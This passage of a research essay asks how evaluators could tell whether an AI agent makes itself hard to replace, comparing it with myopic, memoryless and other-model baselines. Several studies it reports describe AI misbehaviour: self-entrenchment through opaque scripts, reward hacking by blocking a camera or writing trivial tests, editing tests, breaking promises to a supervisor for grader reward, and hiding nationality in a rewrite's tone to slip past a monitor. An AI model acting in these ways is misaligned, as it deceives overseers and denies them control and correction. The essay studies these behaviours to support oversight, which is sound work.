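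Memory that the successor can read helps to distinguish what the agent knows from what it withholds. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that saves task settings, generated code and version history, but never transcripts or reasoning, in a workspace that a colleague can load. At the invoice firm, the evaluator can give the successor the deployed agent's notes at the end of the year, without a rerun. Or she can rerun the year and tell the agent on the first day that its successor will read everything it writes. If the notes become much clearer, the agent may have been deliberately obscure before, but a clerk would probably also write more clearly if she expected a colleague to read her notes.

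## The myopic baseline

An evaluator can make an agent memoryless by deleting files, but an agent becomes myopic only through training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model act, scores the results with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. An action can also affect rewards that arrive much later. The discount factor, $\gamma$, sets how much those later rewards count. If $R_{t+1}$ is the reward straight after the action at step $t$, training credits the action with

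$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

An agent is myopic when $\gamma$ is 0, because only the immediate reward, $R_{t+1}$, counts. If $\gamma$ is 1, a reward a thousand steps later counts just as much as the immediate one.

Suppose the invoice agent could spend some of today's effort on making itself harder to replace. Doing so lowers today's reward by $c$ and raises the next one by $B$, so training favours it if $\gamma B > c$. With $\gamma = 0$ the left side is zero, and no future benefit can make up for even a small loss of reward today. If $c = 0$, myopic training neither favours nor discourages the behaviour, and the model may keep a habit it already had.

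A myopic agent can keep all its notes, and it may also be able to plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that myopically trained agents can still act over long periods, just as models trained only to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs. Myopic training removes the reward for arranging the future but may not remove the model's knowledge of how to do it.

Myopic training also removes the reward for helpful preparation. Explaining the tax script takes time today and helps only a later reader, so a myopic agent has no trained reason to do it. Its folder may be harder to take over than the deployed agent's for this harmless reason, and the comparison would then understate the deployed agent's excess switching costs.

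### Testing whether a learner is myopic

Setting $\gamma$ to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) check for this behaviour with two small problems they call unit tests. In both, a learner can improve its later scores by giving up some of its present score to change what it will face next, and it fails the test if it does so.

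In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
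|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Its advantage over cooperating is therefore $0.5 - \gamma$, so an agent trained with $\gamma = 0$ should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the agent is giving up present reward to increase its own future reward.

Simple learners trained in the usual way almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners during training. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had $\gamma = 0$, but large populations often failed both tests. Large populations are more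 likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

One explanation is that the outer loop responds to effects that each learner ignores. A cooperative learner does better over several rounds, so the outer loop copies it. But learners also failed when the outer loop compared them after every step, using only that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is collecting the benefit. Similarly, an invoice agent might look fast this month because of private shortcuts it built last month. A developer who selects agents by this month's speed would then favour agents that build such shortcuts, even without considering later months.

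The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with $\gamma = 0$. The learner usually repeated its last move, so defecting usually followed defection and earned −0.5, while cooperating usually followed cooperation and earned 0. This made defecting look worse than it was. The failures depended on a particular starting point, but they persisted in much longer runs.

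### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping. They made several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step, so another learner faced the results of its actions. A learner that cooperated now raised a competitor's next reward instead of its own, which gave it no advantage over that competitor when the outer loop compared them.

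Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

Swapping did not work in a simulation of a news recommender. The recommender predicted which of ten types of article a user would click and put the most likely one at the top. Seeing an article made users more interested in that type, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, which selected for accuracy, the recommenders learned faster and predicted better, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly made learning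 harder.

Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the environment drifted apart. All the copies began with the same users, but each recommender changed its own users, so the best article to show in one copy could be wrong in another. In the dilemma, by contrast, the copies could differ only in the previous move, and defecting gave the highest immediate reward in all of them.

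As with the recommender, a developer could move an invoice agent to another firm's folder every month during training, so that anything it built to protect its position would benefit a different agent. But the firms have different suppliers, so an agent that moves every month might never learn to handle any of them well.

### Myopia at every selection step

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the invoice agent with $\gamma = 0$. She lets each run a test firm for three months and releases the one that costs least in the third month. The released agent is no longer a clean myopic baseline, because her choice rewards preparation even though no training update did. A version that built itself shortcuts in the first two months will be cheaper in the third.

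In the behavioral selection model, selection also includes decisions about which AI model stays in service, and these decisions can likewise reward effects that took months to appear.

The developer could keep her choice myopic by giving every version the same frozen folder, which none of them had worked on, and scoring only the next action. No version could then benefit from its own earlier work. She would also have to apply this rule when choosing the learning rate, when to stop training and which run to keep.

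### Why a myopic agent is not a neutral one

Even an agent that passes all these tests changes the place where it works. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares three recommenders on simulated users: one trained to maximise long-run engagement, a myopic one trained to maximise only immediate engagement, and one that shows items at random. The paper calls the changes in taste under the random recommender "natural", using them to approximate what would happen with no recommender.

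The simulation represented each user's taste as an angle and started every user near 130 degrees. Users near two other angles chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Users also gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see.

The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but much less. Under the random recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

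Carroll and colleagues measured these changes by asking how much users would have valued the same items if their tastes had developed differently. The table gives the total value of the items each user chose, averaged over users.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Long-horizon recommender | Myopic recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user developed with this recommender | 7.49 | 5.71 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 1.99 |
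| Those the user would have had with random items | −1.09 | 2.01 |

Their measure of distance from the natural change is the top row minus the bottom row. This is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.70 for the myopic one, or 43% as much. An evaluator who used only the myopic baseline would find an excess of 4.88 and might mistake the remaining 3.70 for change that would have happened anyway, although the myopic recommender caused it.

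We can infer little about real users from the effect sizes, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change tastes. But the myopic recommender's choices changed tastes even though training gave it no credit for doing so, and the same can happen outside the simulation.

A myopic invoice agent could lock a firm in the same way. Each day it might patch whichever script failed, because that was the quickest way to get the invoices paid, and after a year nobody else could understand the scripts. Counting only the switching costs above the myopic baseline would leave out this kind of lock-in.

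Invoices have no obvious natural baseline. Users can still read articles that a recommender picks at random, but an agent that acted at random would pay the wrong suppliers. A closer equivalent might be a quantilizer, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as an agent that chooses at random among the actions with the highest expected value. The invoice agent could list several sound ways to record a freight exception and pick one at random. The resulting folder would show how much lock-in arises when the agent does not choose its own conventions.

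### Myopic training of language models

The learners in the prisoner's dilemma were tiny, with a single adjustable number in the policy. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models myopically to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its developers would not want.

A purely myopic agent has no reason to do preparatory work, so they added an approval reward. An overseer estimates how useful an action will be later, without seeing what actually follows. If $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval, the agent learns to maximise

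$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

for its present step alone. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Any foresight the agent learns from this reward comes from the overseer's judgement and not from results the agent achieved.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the code earned reward for passing them. Ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the code's later reward, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. MONA used the same rewards but credited each step only with its own reward. The resulting model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

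Another experiment was closer to an agent leaving itself a hidden note. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

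After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised this. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the score was about the best possible without using it.

The result depended on how the overseer set its approval. In a variation, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval for the first step. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, even though its own training was still myopic. In the invoice case, an overseer would also bring later effects back into training by waiting to see whether a script saved time the next month before approving it.

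Those two experiments had only two steps each. To test longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. The agent could score twice by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. They found that agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to do this.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checks previously released data from a neural network trained on this task. After ordinary training, the network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. After MONA, it never blocked the camera and did as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best of the resulting agents never blocked the camera, but it did as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and notes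 that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

### What myopic training costs and what it leaves in place

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA earns less reward than an ordinary one, almost by definition. It also cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see the strategy's value. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still usually detect and correct.

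This cost also affects the baseline, because a myopic agent that pays more invoices wrongly leaves its successor more to repair, which shrinks the excess over the baseline.

Approval can also have the opposite effect. An overseer who likes clear documentation might train a myopic agent to write more of it than the deployed agent does. The deployed agent would then show excess switching costs even if it had never sought influence. The evaluator could therefore use two myopic baselines, one with approval and one without. An excess over both would be harder to attribute to the overseer's taste in documentation.

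Neither baseline is certain to be free of influence-seeking. Farquhar and colleagues show that myopic training removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but they do not claim that it prevents an agent from doing so. An action rewarded now may happen to set up a later advantage. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer, who might approve an opaque script because it looks sophisticated. A model may also have acquired a character earlier in training that leads it to do things the myopic rewards never encouraged.

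### Could anyone build a myopic version of a current agent?

A developer could in principle train a myopic agent, but current practice is the opposite. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 for language models and give the reward only at the end of a response. The paper treats each token as an action. If a developer changed $\gamma$ to 0 and nothing else, only the last token would get any credit.

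She would therefore have to choose larger steps and score each one. For the invoice agent, a step might be everything it does between one tool result and the next. If she treated a whole day as one step, training could still reward a plan that began in the morning and produced its benefit in the afternoon. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

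*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports that a single reward at the end provides less information about each step as tasks get longer, so much recent work tries to supply rewards along the way. But step-by-step rewards do not make training myopic. Ordinary training in the loan experiment had a reward at each step, and the model still learned to prepare for the later step. The survey also describes methods that score a step by completing the task from there and checking the result, which makes the step's score depend on later outcomes.

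The choice of starting model is another difficulty. If the developer gives the finished agent some myopic training, the agent may keep behaviour that its earlier training favoured. A cleaner comparison starts from a copy saved before any long-horizon training. The developer trains one version of that copy with $\gamma = 1$ and another with $\gamma = 0$, using the same tasks and rewards, and both then do the year's invoices. An outside evaluator could attempt this with a model whose weights are public, but would need the developer's help for most commercial agents.

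The developer could also train versions that get credit for the next 5 or 20 steps and see whether takeover cost rises with the horizon. The relationship may not be smooth. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 and one that considers two steps earns −91.

No published study appears to have trained a myopic version of a leading agent to do work that lasts months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that most related methods had not been tested on frontier systems and counts MONA as an exception, but MONA's language-model experiments lasted only two steps.

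### Telling an agent to be short-sighted

Instructing the deployed agent to consider only today's invoices would take far fewer resources, but it would leave the trained model unchanged. The discount factor affects which habits training strengthens, and the instruction comes after training. A habit of writing scripts that only the agent understands could survive the instruction, because following it requires no thought about tomorrow. An agent that deliberately sought influence could also appear to comply.

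The effect of an instruction may not last either, as Orlanski and colleagues found when they asked agents for clean code. An agent that takes the instruction literally might also stop documenting its work, because documentation doesn't help with today's invoices. That would raise the baseline's takeover cost and hide part of the excess.

No published study appears to have compared prompted short-sightedness with myopic training. An evaluator who can only prompt the agent could run it under three conditions: told to consider only today, told to make the work easy to hand over, and told nothing about the future. A large difference in takeover cost would show that the agent can leave a clearer folder when asked. A small difference would not rule out an effect of training, because all three conditions use the same trained model.

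## Baselines from differently trained models

An evaluator who cannot train a myopic agent can still compare the deployed agent with differently trained agents, ranging from closely related models to a human clerk.

| Baseline | What it shares with the deployed agent | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy of the same model | All training up to that point | The later training |
| Same starting model, different reward | Architecture and all earlier training | The reward |
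| Another developer's model | Much of the public text it learned from, and similar methods | Private data, rewards, design |
| Human clerk | The task | Almost everything else |

A baseline model closely related to the deployed agent writes and plans in much the same way, which keeps $D$, every difference other than influence-seeking, small. But it is also more likely to share any tendency the agent has to seek influence, which would contaminate the baseline. A more distantly related model is less likely to share that tendency, but its folder will differ from the agent's for many other reasons.

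### Checkpoints of one model

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage shows what that stage changed, but the result can depend on which checkpoint is the baseline. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour.

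| Checkpoint | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people or models prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 31.6% |
| Final release | 11.8% |

The step-600 checkpoint scores 6.6 points above the first row and 6.6 points below the second. An evaluator could therefore report that training had strengthened or weakened the tendency, depending on which baseline she used. She should choose the checkpoint before she sees any results, based on the training stage she wants to test.

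Some of these differences could be chance, since the 95% interval at step 200 runs from 34% to 58%. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that step. The scenarios also measure what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may be weak evidence of what the folder it would leave after a year of work would look like.

Training can change a model's style as well as its aims. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that preference training made an earlier OLMo model use bold type about six times as often and give longer replies to greetings. Changes like these could make an agent's notes easier or harder to read, so $D$ may not be zero even between neighbouring checkpoints.

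Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cancelled some of the other differences. They studied reward-seeking, which here means following what a grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that would let it finish a coding task.

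| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's excess is 62 points. If the early gap also reflects reward-seeking, the baseline is contaminated and 62 points understates the late checkpoint's tendency. A flaw in the documents that affected both checkpoints equally would cancel out of the excess.

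The late checkpoint might have learned the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, using preferences about coding style. The gaps between these authorities changed little during training, while the gaps involving the grader grew on average. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

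Few outsiders can make such comparisons. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes a shortage of open models with checkpoints from each training stage, and names OLMo, Instella and Llama-3.1 as exceptions. An early checkpoint may also be unable to process a year of invoices.

### The same starting model with a different reward

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained further on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

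The excess for gpt-oss-120b is 53 points, but the released model already shifted by 33 points before the further training. An evaluator who reported only the excess would leave out those 33 points. The difference between the two models also shows that similar training can affect one starting model much more than another.

The models that Redwood Research trained had a different reward from their baselines and also more training. A cleaner design would train the model and its baseline for the same length of time. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to this by starting from the same base model and varying the order of training methods and the mixture of data. In most of its experiments, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the last stage generally began with a model that had no strong preference either way.

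A developer could reward one copy of the invoice agent for correct books and another for both correct books and contract renewals. If the second copy's folders were harder to take over, the renewal reward could be the cause. But two training runs with the same reward can produce different habits, so the developer would need to train several copies with each reward.

### An excess measured across developers

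The nearest published example of an excess over other developers' models comes from *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (May 2026). The paper introduced VIBench, a benchmark that tests whether models favour cloud services sold by their own developer or its partners. It covers 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or passing messages between programs, in which several companies' services would work.

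Ten of the models had ties to Google, OpenAI/Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. The three controls, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known ties to any of these companies. Every model wrote code in single replies (direct generation). Seven of the ten and all three controls also worked as agents, each building ten-file projects.

Let $\hat p_{m,s}$ be the share of model $m$'s output in scenario $s$ that uses its own provider's services, and $\hat p_{\text{ctrl},s}$ the share of the controls' output that uses the same provider's. If a file uses two providers, each gets half. The excess preference is

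$$\text{VIB}_m = \sum_s w_{m,s}\,(\hat p_{m,s} - \hat p_{\text{ctrl},s})$$

where $w_{m,s}$ is the share of the model's outputs that come from scenario $s$. This has the same form as the excess takeover cost, $K(d) - K(b)$, with a choice of provider in place of a successor's effort.

The table gives the excess in percentage points. The last two columns, which cover the agentic runs, show how often the first file used the model's own provider and, when it did, what share of the provider use in four later files also went to that provider.

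| Model | Direct | Agentic | First file | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 | +39.2 | 75.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.5 | +16.3 | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 | +18.2 | 40.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.5 | +6.9 | 27.3% | 58.8% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | +12.2 | +30.8 | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| Amazon Nova-2 Lite | −13.8 | | | |
| IBM Granite 4.0 H Small | +2.9 | +2.4 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
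| IBM Granite 4.0 H Tiny | +2.6 | | | |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.0 | +3.3 | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | +3.1 | | | |

In direct generation, six models significantly favoured their own provider and two significantly disfavoured it. All seven agents significantly favoured theirs.

Averaging the controls hides large differences between them. As an agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71.4% of its output, while Mistral's model used them in 41.8%, DeepSeek's in 37.0% and xAI's in 17.8%. Its excess therefore ranges from 29.6 to 53.6 percentage points, depending on which control serves as the baseline. In direct generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services 4.9 points more often than xAI's model but 9.9 points less often than Mistral's, so even the sign of its excess depends on the baseline.

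Models with no tie to Google can lean strongly towards it. In direct generation, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Google in 44.7% of its output, close to the 47.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In an earlier study, *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in 30 scenarios and found that all of them concentrated on a few providers, most often Google and Amazon. Across the seven models, more than 78.7% of the speech recognition programs used Google's service.

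Zhang and colleagues did not compare affiliated models with unaffiliated controls. In their tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 both preferred Google to Amazon, so Gemini's preference may not be self-favouring. Popularity does not fully explain the shared preferences. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market, according to a report the paper cites, but only 2% of the programs for cloud hosting used its service.

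VIBench's subtraction removes preferences that a model shares with the controls. This is useful for finding what is special about one model, but if every model picks Google, the subtraction removes that preference even though a firm whose agent picks Google is still tied to Google.

### Whether early choices persist in the controls too

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* reports persistence only for the affiliated models, so the 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash has no baseline. A control such as DeepSeek's model might also keep using Google after choosing it in the first file. The controls chose Google often enough that the researchers could probably have calculated their persistence too. If it were also 90%, early choices would affect later ones as strongly in the controls as in Gemini, and Gemini would differ only in how often it chose Google in the first file.

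Persistence may also be good engineering, because a project that uses one provider needs only one account and one set of passwords. The instructions listed all ten files at the start, so a model could have chosen a provider for the whole project before it wrote anything. In that case, the first file would not have caused the later files to match it.

The figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus is harder to explain by a steady preference, because the model chose Alibaba in the first file in only nine of 198 runs. In those nine runs, 77.8% of later provider use also went to Alibaba. Either the first choice influenced the later ones or something about those runs favoured Alibaba throughout. With so few runs, the interval is very wide, from 44% to 100%.

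To measure excess persistence, an evaluator could force the first file to use Google in some runs and Amazon in others, for both affiliated models and controls. The difference in later files between the two sets of runs would show how much the first choice affects each model. Comparing affiliated models with controls would show whether affiliation adds to this effect.

### Why the excess does not show its cause

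A Google model may favour Google's services because its training data included more of Google's code, because Google's engineers rewarded answers that used those services, or because someone chose to promote them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have put good examples of its own services into the training data, deliberately or not. Any of these would produce a positive excess.

The controls cannot separate these explanations, because Google's models differ from DeepSeek's in many ways besides affiliation. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* therefore warns against treating its results as evidence of intent, causal self-preference or any mechanism inside the model. Training two copies of the same starting model, one with Google's own code and one without, would test the data explanation directly.

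The preference also shifted easily. The researchers gave four affiliated models a list of possible services and varied the position of the one from each model's own provider. The agents used that service in 67.3% of the relevant output when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. When it was left off the list, the rate fell to 0.7%, although the instructions still allowed any provider. An agent pursuing its provider's interests might have chosen the service anyway, though it might not have if it wanted to avoid attention.

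The excess in VIBench measures dependence on a provider's services. Even if Gemini deliberately preferred Google, Gemini itself would not be hard to replace, because another company's agent could maintain a program that uses Google's storage, perhaps as easily as Gemini could. Measuring dependence on the agent would require a successor to take over the finished projects.

### Matching the agents' abilities

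A baseline agent that is worse at the work may leave wrong payments for its successor to correct, and one that is better may rely on shortcuts that nobody else understands. Both differences belong to $D$. VIBench used published coding scores to select capable models, but its estimator does not adjust for remaining differences in ability.

The invoice evaluator could choose baseline agents that reconcile about the same share of invoices correctly as the deployed agent. If none matches, she can use several and estimate how takeover cost changes with accuracy. In an invented example, three baseline agents get 90%, 94% and 98% of invoices right and leave takeover costs of 76, 72 and 68 actions. The deployed agent gets 96% right and leaves a takeover cost of 80. A line through the three baselines gives 70 actions at that accuracy, so the deployed agent's excess is 10. Comparing it directly with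 the least accurate baseline agent would give an excess of 4, and comparing it with the most accurate would give 12.

Counting only the invoices that both agents handled correctly is less attractive because it would leave out the most difficult suppliers, who may be the main reason the firm depends on its agent.

Matching agents on accuracy can also remove part of the effect she is looking for. If the deployed agent is accurate because it keeps private notes, the baseline agents that match its accuracy may be the ones that keep private notes too.

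Models of similar ability may also be alike in other ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same provider, the same base architecture or similar size make more similar mistakes, and that more accurate models do too, even after controlling for those factors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases. Both papers studied mistakes on test questions, so they don't show that capable agents also organize folders in similar ways. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that a rival company's best model is an independent baseline.

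### Several baselines and shared training pressures

Using several baseline agents averages out the peculiarities of each but leaves whatever they have in common. If the deviations of $n$ agents have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models estimating rough quantities. At that correlation, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.7. Unlike *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, it could not distinguish the correlation within model families from the correlation between them.

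*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations (0.74 to 0.82) between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. No published study appears to have measured the correlation for takeover costs.

With only a few baselines, an evaluator also can't tell much about whether the deployed agent is unusual. Even if it were no different in kind from three baseline agents, it would have a 25% chance of having the highest takeover cost of the four. The evaluator would need 19 baseline agents to bring that chance down to 5%.

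More baselines do not help if similar training has contaminated all of them. Suppose influence-seeking adds 25 actions for the deployed agent and 15 for every baseline agent, and nothing else differs. Adding ten more baseline agents would make the estimate of influence-seeking's effect more precise, but the estimate would still center on 10 actions instead of 25.

Developers train their models in similar ways, and customers of every developer may keep agents they cannot easily drop. Højmark and colleagues collect signs of reward-seeking from several companies' models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. METR, an evaluation organisation, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. Reward-seeking differs from seeking to stay in use, but its presence in models from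 different companies shows that using another developer's model does not guarantee a clean baseline.

An evaluator looking for a tendency that all current agents share needs a baseline from outside that group. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning might serve if it can do the work. A human clerk has had no such training but may also protect their job, like the secretary in Shleifer and Vishny's example. The clerk's folder would also differ from an agent's in many other ways, and Patel and colleagues found that models tend to do worse on code written by agents than on code written by humans, even when replacement isn't at issue.

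### Combining the memory and model comparisons

The evaluator can also run the other developer's model with and without memory and compare how much memory adds for each model. As before, the figures are invented and count successor actions.

| | Without memory | With memory | Memory adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| Other model | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| Difference | 4 | 10 | 6 |

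Memory raises the takeover cost by 18 actions for the deployed model and by 12 for the other, so only 6 are specific to the deployed model:

$$(80 - 62) - (70 - 58) = 6$$

The bottom row shows that, of the 10 extra actions relative to the other model, 4 are present even without memory and 6 appear only when both agents have memory.

We can treat the 6 actions as suspicious only if we assume that, without influence-seeking, both models would have used memory in the same way, so that it would have added 12 actions for the deployed model too. This assumption may well be false. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the same kind of memory could make one model less accurate and another more accurate. The deployed model could learn more from its notes than the other model does.

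The answer also depends on whether memory adds the same number of actions to both models' takeover costs or raises both by the same percentage. Memory raises the other model's takeover cost by about 21%. The same percentage rise would take the deployed model's cost from 62 actions to about 75, leaving about 5 actions unexplained, instead of the 6 left if memory adds the same number of actions. With other figures, one assumption could leave some actions unexplained while the other leaves none.

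VIBench includes a calculation of this form, with agentic work in place of memory. Moving from direct generation to agentic work raised the use of Google's services by 24.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 4.0 points on average for the controls, a difference of 20.4. But the share rose by 8.1 points for Mistral's model and fell by 1.1 for xAI's, so the difference ranges from 16.3 to 25.5 points depending on the control. An invoice evaluator with several baseline models could likewise check the assumption by seeing whether memory adds a similar amount for each.

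Like the memoryless comparison, the calculation misses any influence-seeking that works without private notes. If both models use private notes to make themselves hard to replace, it also misses the effect they have in common, because that cancels out.

The estimate of 6 actions is also less precise than the simpler excesses, because it combines the errors of four averages. If each average has a standard error of 3 actions and the errors are independent, the estimate has a standard error of 6 actions, as large as the estimate itself. Halving that standard error would take about four times as many workflows.

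## Whether the excess comes from influence-seeking

Suppose the deployed agent shows an excess over every baseline, and the evaluator has ruled out chance and differences in accuracy. Something about the agent other than influence-seeking could still be making its folder harder to take over. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, without working against anyone. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on telling malign intent from confusion, therefore begins an investigation by listing hypotheses. The invoice agent's excess has at least six possible explanations besides influence-seeking.

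| Explanation | What the evaluator would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Greater skill | The excess comes from suppliers that only the deployed agent handles correctly, and a short explanation from the agent removes most of it |
| More ambitious solutions | The excess disappears when every agent has to build the same fixed list of features |
| Coding style | The same tangles appear in throwaway scripts that nobody will inherit |
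| Provider preference | The excess disappears when every agent has to use the same cloud services |
| Surrounding software | The excess stays with the agent program when the evaluator swaps the models inside it |
| Users' own reliance | Clerks lose as much skill after working with any agent that does the same share of the work |

None of these observations rules out influence-seeking. An agent could choose an ambitious solution to entrench itself, as managers do in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Giving every agent the same list of features would then remove the excess, but it would also remove the agent's means of entrenching itself.

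### Lock-in that the firm creates

Sometimes the firm itself entrenches the agent. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes organisations that fit their workflows, knowledge bases and evaluation procedures to one AI model or platform. The invoice firm's IT staff might have spent the year adjusting tool descriptions and checks to suit the deployed agent. To test for this, the evaluator can run the year twice, once with the deployed model in a plain agent program and once with another model in the firm's adapted program.

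The clerks may also have become less able to work without the agent. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), people who normally used language models at work kept diaries while doing without them. One, who had got used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it, called themself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, treats functional dependence as a natural result of productive use. A takeover test with an AI successor mostly misses the clerks' dependence, so the evaluator would have to give them a batch of invoices to reconcile unaided.

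Training can also encourage reliance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users prefer models that flatter and validate them, and that this behaviour increases their trust and reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct. Training a model on such ratings could lead it to build reliance even if it never aims to.

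### Changing what the agent gains

A stronger test varies whether the agent benefits from being hard to replace, while keeping the invoices, tools and instructions the same. If the agent makes its folder obscure to keep its position, the folder should become clearer when obscurity no longer helps. Obscurity that comes from the agent's coding style should remain.

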